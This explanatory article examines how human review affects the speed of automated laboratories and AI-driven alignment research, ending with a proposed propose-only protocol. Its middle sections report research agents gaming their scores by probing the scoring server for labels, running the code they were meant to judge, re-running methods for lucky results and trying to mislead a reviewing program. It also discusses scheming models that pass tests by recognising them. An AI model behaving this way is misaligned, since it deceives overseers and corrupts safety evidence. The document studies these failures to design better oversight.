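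Suppose the experiment is a 2-hour computer simulation of how a drug fits into the bacterial pump. If each run waits 24 hours for a person, the cycle takes 26 hours instead of 2, or 13 times as long. In a 30-day month, the laboratory completes 27 simulations instead of 360.

The person reviewing the simulation may spend only ten minutes reading, while the request sits in an inbox for the rest of the day. A request sent at 5 p.m. on Friday may wait 64 hours. If someone on call answered within half an hour, the cycle would be only 25% longer than with no review. Shortening the wait is therefore worth trying before removing the reviewer.

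Some fields use methods that could not work if a person had to approve every step. Zitnik notes that in mathematics and program search, where software can check a candidate at almost no cost, methods that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have improved results that had stood for decades. In biomedicine each test is slow and expensive, so a day spent on human review matters much less.

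### What faster proposing can achieve

Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl proposed for computers in the 1960s, gives the overall gain from speeding up one part of a process:

Speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the total time that the part takes up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes.

Suppose a cycle in the laboratory with the resistant bacteria takes 30 working days: 6 for reading and proposing, 2 for review, 15 for the experiment and 7 for interpretation. Reading and proposing take 20% of the total. If an AI system does them 200 times faster, the whole cycle speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.8 + 0.2 / 200), or about 1.25. Instant proposals would give almost the same speed-up, because the other 24 days remain. The table shows what happens as the laboratory speeds up other parts too.

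| What gets faster | Length of cycle | Speed-up | Review's share of the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 days | 1 | 7% |
| Proposing, 200 times | 24.0 days | 1.25 | 8% |
| Proposing, and interpretation 10 times | 17.7 days | 1.7 | 11% |
| Proposing, interpretation, and execution 10 times | 4.2 days | 7.1 | 47% |

Dropping the two days of review would shorten the cycle by about 8% in the second row and by nearly half in the last. Pressure to remove people will therefore grow as robots and analysis software improve, even if reviewers remain just as quick and useful.

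Amdahl's law describes only how much faster each cycle can get. A proposing system could help more by reducing the number of cycles. If a laboratory normally needs ten cycles to find a useful drug and a better shortlist cuts that to five, the search takes half as long even if no step gets faster. There is still little evidence that proposing systems improve hit rates in this way, but such an improvement would be a much better reason to adopt one than fast proposals.

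### Reviewing in batches

If a person approves k experiments in one sitting, the wait per experiment is the total wait divided by k. For example, twelve 2-hour simulations approved together after a 24-hour wait take 48 hours if they run one after another, or 4 hours each. That is twice as long as with no review, compared with 13 times as long if each simulation had its own 24-hour wait.

The drawback is that the result of one experiment can't guide the choice of others in the same batch. Suppose the laboratory wants to find the lowest of 16 antibiotic doses that stops growth in a simulation, and knows that the highest dose works. If it tests one dose at a time, it can start in the middle and rule out half the remaining doses after each result, so it needs four tests. If it approves all the tests at once, it needs 15. A compromise is to test three evenly spaced doses in one batch, then three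 more in the gap where the answer must lie.

| Way of working | Tests | Human reviews | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | 4 | 0 | 8 hours |
| A review before every test | 4 | 4 | 104 hours |
| Two batches of three | 6 | 2 | 60 hours |
| One batch of 15 | 15 | 1 | 54 hours |
| One review of the whole search plan | 4 | 1 | 32 hours |

Two batches take almost the same time as one large batch and use less than half as many tests. In the last row, which does better still, the reviewer approves the 16 doses and the rule for choosing the next one, and software then runs the search without further approval. This works when the reviewer can judge every experiment the rule might choose. It works less well if a surprising result partway through the search should have changed the question, because nobody looks at the results until the end.

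A laboratory would usually run a batch of 21-day cell experiments side by side on one plate, so review adds almost no time per experiment. The main constraint is that the laboratory can learn from one round to the next only every three weeks. Reviewers can read the next shortlist while the cells grow without delaying the work, but they then choose without the current results. It is better to discard bad proposals during the three weeks and make the final choice once the data arrive.

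### The yeast laboratory at Chalmers

Closed-loop laboratories show which human steps remain when a team tries to remove them. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that studies baker's yeast. The laboratory uses Eve's equipment, and Ross King is the study's senior author.

Software searched about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for patterns and linked them to measurements of amino acids. This produced 1,933 hypotheses, for example that yeast containing more of a certain amino acid would survive a certain poison better. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then wrote experimental plans and turned them into instructions for robots, which grew the yeast for 20 hours, measured its growth and prepared samples for chemical analysis.

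The team tested eight of the 1,933 hypotheses with new experiments and checked a ninth against data it already had. In three of the eight experiments, the yeast's resistance changed in the predicted direction. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments* describes the laboratory as combining its technologies to test thousands of possible relationships, but nearly all of these were untested hypotheses. Growing yeast for all 1,933, one plate at a time, would take almost four and a half years.

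The system therefore proposed experiments much faster than the laboratory could run them, and human review was not the bottleneck. People prepared stock solutions, moved some plates, carried data between machines that were not on the same network, and checked every plan for safety. A one-hour safety check would add 5% to a 20-hour experiment. The schedule also suits people fairly well, because a culture started at noon finishes at 8 a.m., which leaves a technician four hours to move the plates and approve the next plan before the next noon start.

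Reusing data saved more time than dropping the safety check would have. The ninth hypothesis concerned proline, an amino acid the team had already used as a control. A search of the stored results found no sign of the predicted effect, so the team could set the hypothesis aside without a 20-hour run. Any laboratory can do the same if it records its failures and controls in a searchable form.

Brunnsåker and colleagues think better robots could take over the plate transfers and software might eventually take over the safety reviews, though they call this an area of active development. The transfers are the better target for automation because people contribute only manual labor to them.

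### Six rounds in six months

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with a robotic laboratory in Boston, ran a much larger closed loop. They wanted to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell contents instead of in living cells. GPT-5 chose the ingredients, robots mixed and measured them, and the results went back to GPT-5 for the next round. No person approved individual reactions, but a program checked that the robots could carry out each design.

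In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues report testing 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates over six rounds. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives higher totals of more than 36,000 mixtures and 580 plates. The best mixture made protein at $422 per gram, 40% below the $698 the team calculated from another group's published results.

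The six rounds took six months, although a reaction needs only about 20 hours to incubate. Incubation would have taken five days in total if all the plates in each round had incubated together. The robots needed time to fill and read an average of 80 plates a round, but people also had a lot to do. Identical reactions gave very different results, according to GPT-5's early notes. The staff diluted some stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them accurately, and tested by hand which ones formed solids. They also bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, switched to a different DNA template and improved the preparation of the cell contents.

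Some of these steps made the later rounds worth running. After the staff changed the solutions, the typical variation between identical reactions on a plate was 17%, compared with more than 40% on some early plates. Keeping the original solutions would have made the loop faster, but GPT-5 would have received much noisier data.

According to OpenAI, GPT-5 needed three rounds and two months to set the record once it had internet access, analysis tools and relevant papers. The new DNA template and cell preparation arrived at about the same time, so the two-month result reflects the work of both the model and the staff. OpenAI acknowledges people were still needed to improve protocols and handle reagents.

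### A faster recipe for a semi-automated reactor

When Schmidgall and colleagues connected a version of Co-Scientist to a reactor, one step became much faster than the rest. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* reports that the system took minutes to adapt recipes for growing three thin semiconductors. According to a Japanese summary on TechFeed, this previously took days, and people still loaded the samples by hand.

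Suppose writing a recipe used to take three days, and loading the reactor, growing the material and examining it take another day. If writing the recipe now takes ten minutes, that step is 432 times faster but the whole cycle is only about four times faster, which is still very useful. However, the crystals from the fast mode were smaller and less uniform than those from optimised recipes, so a laboratory that needs the better crystals wouldn't get the full speedup.

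The team also used Co-Scientist to look for a safer way to make MXenes, layered materials that usually require toxic etching chemicals. After 25 rounds of human feedback, the project produced a layered material similar to the target, but its atomic structure is still unconfirmed. Review time matters more in a project like this because it recurs. If each round left the reactor idle for a working day, 25 rounds would add five working weeks.

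### One laboratory, with and without human judgement

Few teams have run the same equipment both with and without human steps. Feng, Ye and Fan (2025), in *Towards an AI Fluid Scientist*, did so with an automated water tunnel at Westlake University in China. The tunnel holds two cylinders, one behind the other. A motor shakes the front one, and the rear one hangs on springs and vibrates in the disturbed water, much as pipes under an oil platform do.

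In the first mode, a language model proposed hypotheses and experiments, and people chose among them, judged the results and gave feedback after each step. The work took 122 experiments in four rounds, out of more than 3,000 possible combinations of settings. The model first predicted that shaking the front cylinder near the rear one's natural frequency of 0.6 Hz would make the rear one vibrate more. Instead, shaking it at 0.7 to 0.8 Hz cut the vibration by up to 68%. The first round had no runs with the front cylinder still, so the second added them for comparison. Later rounds searched in smaller steps and found the strongest effect at 0.82 Hz, which cut the vibration by 74% to 77.5% at the closer spacings.

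In the second mode, a person typed a number to choose one of five hypotheses and then took no further part. The software planned experiments, ran them, decided whether the evidence was sufficient and wrote a paper. Feng and colleagues report 222 experiments in five rounds, but the rounds they describe add up to 314. The last round repeated the original 96 settings to check the results, which is sensible for experiments that take few resources to run.

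The automated mode therefore used between 1.8 and 2.6 times as many experiments. Human feedback may have saved tunnel time, but the two modes also investigated different questions and used different language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with human feedback and qwen-plus without it. The main text gives no clock times, so it is unclear which mode finished sooner.

Feng and colleagues say that the mode with people often gives better results, because the software that judges whether a hypothesis has been confirmed tends to do so too readily. They don't report the size of the difference, but the problem is serious for this design because the same software decides when to stop. If it wrongly confirms a hypothesis, it will end the search early and report success. A proper comparison would give both modes the same question and model, time them from start to finish, and have an outside expert rate the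 conclusions without knowing which mode produced them.

### What a speed-up claim leaves out

A claim that a system such as Robin works 200 times faster than people could be true of reading papers and writing proposals even if the whole cycle is only 1.25 times faster, as in the earlier example. People still had to run Robin's assays. To interpret a claimed speedup, a reader needs to know which steps were timed and what they were compared with.

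Comparisons between search methods are sometimes simulated. Clio, an automated system that chose and tested battery electrolyte mixtures, found good ones in 42 experiments. *AI for Science in Space* (2026) notes that Clio's reported sixfold advantage over random search came from simulations, not from physical searches run side by side. Random search is also a weak baseline, since chemists don't pick mixtures at random.

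Other figures cover only one step. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a team that tested 30 catalysts in two hours, but that excludes the time robots took to make the metal powders beforehand. The same team let scientists inspect the machine-learning model's rules and edit them directly, using what they knew about the chemistry. Unlike an hour spent approving one experiment, an hour spent correcting a model can improve every later round.

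Set-up time is easy to leave out too. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Self-Building Labs* that automated laboratories can run only the procedures they were built for, and that adapting one to a new experiment takes extensive manual engineering. If the adaptation takes 30 working days and automation then saves one day per experiment, it takes 30 experiments to recover the set-up time, so testing only four drugs would be faster by hand.

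A measured cycle time can also leave out the time needed to check the result. *MatOS* (2026) reports that a 2023 study featuring A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes solid materials, was corrected in 2026. The correction concerned which materials A-Lab had made and whether they were new. *MatOS* concludes that records from autonomous experiments still need independent verification. If a few days of checking would have caught such a problem before publication, they were worth including in the cycle.

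### Which human steps to keep

An experiment's hazards and whether its effects can be undone should matter more than how long it takes. If a run could hurt someone, release something dangerous or use up an irreplaceable sample, a person should approve it before it starts, however long the wait.

For everything else, the laboratory can divide the review time by the time the rest of the cycle takes. If the result is below about 10%, it should review every proposal, because skipping reviews would save almost no time. The 10% is a judgement, and a laboratory in a hurry might choose 5%. Above that level, a person can approve a range of experiments and a rule for stopping, let the software work within those limits, and read the results at fixed times. The table applies this to four experiments, each with a one-day review.

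| Experiment | Length of cycle compared with no review | Can people undo it? | Human steps to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21-day test of approved drugs on ordinary cells | 1.05 times | Yes | Approve each proposal |
| 2-hour simulation | 13 times | Yes | Approve a search plan, then check results daily |
| 2-hour test on the last of a patient's cells | 13 times | No | Approve each run |
| 20-hour culture of a dangerous strain | 2.2 times | Perhaps not | Safety committee approves each run; a technician can stop it |

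Laboratories need to decide separately whether to automate interpretation. Software can read a result and use it to choose the next experiment inside an approved range, because a mistake there only means doing another run. A person should check the raw data before the laboratory publishes the result, moves outside the range or spends a lot of money on a follow-up. Robots can take over physical chores such as moving plates whenever they are cheaper than people, as long as somebody still looks at the plates.

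Whoever approves a range of experiments also has to consider what carries over from one run to the next. Suppose a robot tests low doses of an antibiotic on resistant bacteria every night. If it started each culture from the previous night's survivors, it would breed a more resistant strain, even though each test on its own would be short, cheap and harmless. The approval should therefore require a fresh culture from the freezer for every run.

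## Using the arrangement for research on AI safety

Experiments in AI safety research are often very fast, and mistakes in the research are often hard to undo. A typical test trains a small model for half an hour, so waiting 24 hours for a reviewer makes each round of testing 49 times as long. But if the research wrongly concludes that a powerful AI system is safe, its developer may release the system before anyone finds the error.

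Much of this research concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers and users intend. An AI system might propose ways to train a model not to deceive people, or tests for whether it deceives them.

### Why this case is harder

A drug's effect on the resistant bacteria doesn't depend on who or what proposed it. But in safety research, the system proposing experiments may be closely related to the model being tested, and its advice may affect how developers train its successors. A system with its own aims could steer researchers towards tests that its successors would pass. MONA and Scientist AI are meant to remove the motive for such steering, but an honest system can still give bad advice.

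*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research agent that names a file "scheming_test.py". An AI system is scheming if it secretly pursues a goal. The model under test could read the file name and behave well only for the test. A human researcher would be unlikely to make that mistake, so a human reviewer might not think to look for it.

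Many safety questions also lack a clear test. Nobody can safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a disaster and watch what it does. Researchers instead collect indirect evidence, such as answers to questions about honesty or behaviour in simulated scenarios, and judge how much it reveals. Drug researchers also use indirect evidence, such as experiments on cells, but most drugs go through clinical trials before doctors prescribe them, whereas a safety team may have no later test that is both realistic and safe.

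### Nine agents and one score

Anthropic published two studies in 2026 in which AI agents both proposed and ran experiments. The first, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used a stand-in for the future problem of how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A weak language model took the place of the people, and a stronger one took the place of the advanced system. In the main task, the models judged which of two chatbot replies was better. The weak model labelled examples, often wrongly, and the strong model learned from them. The agents had to find a training method that drew on the strong model's existing knowledge so that it could outperform the weak one.

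The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

Performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ideal score − teacher's score)

The ideal is the accuracy the student would reach if it learned from correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ideal is 80%, a method that gets the student to 70% recovers half the gap and scores 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best result was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. In the example, a student at 0.23 is right 64.6% of the time, and a student at 0.97 is right 79.4% of the time.

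The comparison favors the agents. The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents also worked for 800 hours in total, whereas two people could work at most 336 hours in a week. The agents could submit answers to the scoring server as often as they liked, so they were in effect practicing on the test, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge.

The agents' methods worked less reliably on other tasks and on a larger model. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's summary of the study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on computer code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code. The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, and found no significant gain. The summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it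 as one that scored 0.78, so the team may never have tried the 0.97 method on a model that large.

Some agents raised their scores without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually right, and told the student to choose it and ignore the teacher. Others ran the computer programs they were supposed to judge. Agents also changed a single answer, resubmitted, and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. Limiting submissions worked only when agents were allowed about ten across hundreds of hours.

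### Ten failures and 28 researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) covers ten problems that chatbots already have, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a training method that made a small open model behave better.

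For each failure, the score was the geometric mean of a method's results on three to five public tests. A method that closes 90% of the gap to a perfect result on one test and 10% on another scores 0.3, while one that closes 50% on both scores 0.5. An agent therefore gains little from exploiting a single test. The top method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on a test that the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

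For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each and contributed 30 ideas on seven of the ten failures. All of the researchers had written a paper on at least one of the failures. The team carried out their ideas and scored them in the same way. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison between the agents and the researchers, because the researchers never saw their scores and couldn't revise their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which were lucky. On three of the seven failures, none of the researchers' ideas both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities. A second attempt might have fixed some of those.

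The team then started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups reached similar scores. This suggests that the starting point matters little when attempts take few resources and the score is informative. It doesn't show that human ideas are useless, because the agents could abandon a human idea after a fair try, and both groups had access to the same literature survey. In the earlier study, however, the nine agents did much better when each received a different, loosely worded direction. Variety may have mattered more than expertise there, but giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help in the August study.

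The August results also suggest a side effect that the automatic checks missed. A method failed if it made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. The check on instruction-following used 200 prompts, so it could miss a fall of 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Any one of these falls could be noise, but if rises and falls were equally likely, all ten would fall only about once in 1,000 times. Some of the ten results share a starting model, so the true chance is somewhat higher, but a person who sees all ten together has good reason to suspect that the methods make models worse at following instructions.

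Software flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 cases, the agent had re-run the same method hoping for a lucky score, and in eight it had tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. None of the 39 became a reported result. Claude Opus 4.8 both powered the agents and confirmed the cases, so it may miss the same things they do, and 2.4% is best read as a minimum.

At the end of the study, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an automated alignment audit. The released version, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

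### What a propose-only version would have kept and lost

People chose the problems and the measures of success in both studies, and they would still do so if the system could only propose experiments. The system could also still explain its methods in writing. In the August study, each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before training began and couldn't change the text after seeing the result. Reviewing such proposals need not take long, since Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding the agents' solutions than they would have spent devising their own.

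A system without access to the experiments also couldn't probe the scoring server or re-run a method until it scored well by chance. It could still propose that the student always choose the most common answer, but a person reading the proposal would see that it had nothing to do with learning from a weak teacher.

The main drawback would be slower learning. During development, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and agents that worked from this pool did much worse. The pool leaned heavily towards a few approaches, and many ideas that sounded sensible failed in practice. These runs were preliminary, so the finding is only suggestive. The 28 human researchers similarly handed over written ideas without ever seeing the results, and their ideas also did worse than agents that could learn from results.

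A laboratory can avoid the worst of this by asking for a new list after each batch of experiments and returning the full logs to the system. If the laboratory tested 150 methods in batches of five, with a 24-hour wait before each batch, the search would take about a month instead of two days. Nobody has measured how much of the agents' advantage would remain.

### The case for automating testable research first

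In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that people can safely hand over some kinds of alignment research earlier than others. He sorts research by how people judge it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a score improved. In what he calls normal science, no single score is enough to judge the work, but experiments or mathematics can expose a bad idea. In conceptual research, people can only think the argument through, as they do in philosophy.

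People have a good record of judging the first two kinds of research, so Carlsmith expects them to be able to check large amounts of it when AI systems do the work. That work could improve the methods for judging conceptual research. For example, AI systems could study whether a model that learns from easy physics problems stays reliable on harder ones, or develop better ways to detect scheming. He accepts that the plan could fail if the AI systems are already scheming, or if developers don't allow enough time for the work.

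Anthropic's studies support the first part of this argument. People can interpret the claim that a method reduced sycophancy on a particular test, and they can repeat the test. But a score of 0.97 can't show whether a small model learning from a smaller one reveals anything about people supervising far more capable systems, because that is a conceptual question. Carlsmith's categories therefore apply better to the steps of a project than to whole projects, since a study can begin as number-go-up work and end with a conclusion that people can judge only by argument.

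He is also cautious about how far better methods can help an unqualified judge. He doubts that a large team of average online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if someone split the task into small pieces and AI systems debated each one. The same caution applies to a safety team that can't follow a proposal without help.

### How honest research could still mislead

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argued in May 2026 that automated alignment research could produce a convincing but false case for safety even if no AI system tries to sabotage the research. Their argument has five steps.

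1. Before releasing a new system, its developer needs an estimate of how likely it is to be scheming. The estimate has to be accurate as well as low.
2. Making that estimate involves tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One is deciding how much a test of honesty says about behaviour after release. Another is combining many studies that share assumptions.
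3. Mistakes in these tasks will therefore survive review, whether people or AI systems do the research.
4. Mistakes by AI systems may be harder to find. Training on human approval leaves behind the errors that people tend to miss. Some errors won't look like human ones, some arguments may be too difficult to follow, and reviewers will have more work to read. Systems that share their training will also tend to make the same mistakes.
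5. Later experiments correct such mistakes in most sciences. Here, the developer may release a dangerous system before the correction arrives.

A calculation shows why shared assumptions matter. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the next system is scheming. Each study always gives a reassuring result if the system isn't scheming, and does so half the time if it is. After ten independent reassuring studies, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.02%. Suppose instead that all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, and that the studies always look reassuring when the assumption is false. The chance of scheming is then about 2.5%, roughly 100 times higher. Further studies that rely on the same assumption would barely reduce it.

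People could carry out all ten studies perfectly and still misjudge what the results mean together, so having them run the experiments does little to prevent that mistake. The arrangement does limit the volume of work, and the people involved know exactly what they ran. However, Bowkis and colleagues list deciding which research directions deserve resources among the tasks that are hard to supervise, and a proposing system takes over much of that decision. If its shortlist contains ten studies that share a hidden assumption, people may do honest work and still arrive at 0.02%.

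The first, second and fifth steps are persuasive. The fourth is plausible, but nobody has compared rates of undetected error in human and AI alignment research. Human researchers also write to please reviewers and learn from the same papers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to find out, such as giving non-experts tasks that only experts can judge and seeing which kinds of assistance help them.

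Their argument is weaker for a small study with a quick, repeatable test, which is where Carlsmith wants to start. They disagree with him more about the next stage. He hopes early work will make the difficult judgements manageable, but they point out that existing methods for supervising capable systems don't yet handle correlated evidence.

### When the original authors marked the agents' work

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle research that has no single score to measure success. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers, one about controlling the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model that works on tables is given unfamiliar data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, and computing time for experiments.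 The papers' original authors then scored the results on a six-point scale, as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

The authors gave one of the agents' papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments, and their early hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But they judged evidence poorly, rejecting promising hypotheses after testing them on small or artificial datasets, then presenting the failures as findings. The agent with the persona question planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five.

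Automated reviewers recognised many of the flaws but listed them beside minor complaints. One agent went through 15 rounds of self-review without an acceptance. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments, and both finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent.

Two papers are a small sample, and the authors knew they were marking AI-written work and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same failures, which makes it less likely that a fault in the original set-up caused them.

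These results support having the system propose experiments while people choose which to run and interpret the outcomes. People could have tested the more ambitious hypotheses fairly before dropping them. The benefit might still have been modest, because the researchers had already thought of similar ideas.

### Where laboratories say people remain

Large AI developers mostly reverse this arrangement, with people choosing the questions and agents running the experiments. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to release a system. Very little of what the agents write is high-level planning.

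Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. This shows that supervision still contributes, though an intervention could be anything from a brief clarification to a complete change of plan. The measurements also relied on software to classify tasks as successful, and OpenAI describes them as preliminary.

Anthropic uses an index to rate AI's involvement in work from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5, where it works without people. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February 2026. Leading means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Claude isn't fully autonomous in any part of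 the work measured.

The index shows who does the work but not how well people supervise it. Mint reports that monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of agent activity a week for automated review, and that about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, reach a person. Researchers also see the work they delegate, so this isn't the only human check. Still, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the slowest step at Anthropic, which gives the company a reason to reduce that review.

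### A protocol for propose-only safety research

Suppose a team of four wants to stop a small chat model from sounding certain when it doesn't know the answer. The steps below include several safeguards from the studies above, but no one has tested the whole protocol.

1. **Write down the claim and what would refute it.** If no experiment could refute the claim, people should make the main argument themselves and use the system only to look for objections.

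2. **Build the tests before asking for proposals.** The team needs a score, a check for side effects, and a hidden test on a computer that the system can't reach. It should use the hidden test only on finalists, or that test will become practice material too. The check for side effects must be large enough to detect the loss that the team cares about. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so if 200 prompts can miss a 12-point fall, reliably detecting a 3-point fall takes about 3,200.

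3. **Choose the directions.** Each member writes down their own ideas first, and the team then asks the system for proposals in several different directions. The proposing system should come from a different developer than the model under test, if possible. It may still suggest similar ideas, but the two are less likely to share a hidden flaw.

4. **Ask for a one-page paper without results.** For each proposal, the system states the method, the expected score, the assumption it relies on and the result that would count against it. Someone saves a copy that nobody can edit. A team member then compares the code with the page and removes file names or wording that would tell the model it is taking a test.

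5. **Approve one night's work at a time.** Ten methods, each run three times for half an hour, take 15 hours on one processor, from 5 p.m. to 8 a.m. A script that people have checked runs the batch and reports all 30 results, so nobody can keep only the lucky ones. The proposing system has no access to the script or the scores while the batch runs. Researchers sometimes train a model to misbehave so that they can study it, and any such proposal needs separate approval and a plan for storing and deleting the model.

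6. **Have two people read the results before the system does.** Each writes one sentence about what happened to the score and another about what that implies for larger models, after reading at least 20 of the model's answers. If their second sentences differ, the team should design another experiment that would show who is right. The system then receives the full logs and writes the next shortlist.

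7. **Keep a list of shared assumptions.** When the team combines its studies, it should treat those that rely on the same untested assumption as roughly one piece of evidence. People should write the overall assessment, and someone outside the team should look for assumptions that the list has missed.

8. **Test the reviewers.** Every few months, a colleague can use an AI system to hide errors in copies of a few finished studies and see how many the team finds. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar exercise for whole research programmes.

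At ten methods a night, the team would need 15 nights to try the 150 methods that the agents in the August study tried in two days or less. It can save time by letting software adjust settings within an approved method, where a bad choice wastes only half an hour. If results on the hidden test keep matching the ordinary score, the team can also approve larger batches. People should still read the results and record the assumptions, because high scores on both tests don't show that either test measures what the team cares about.
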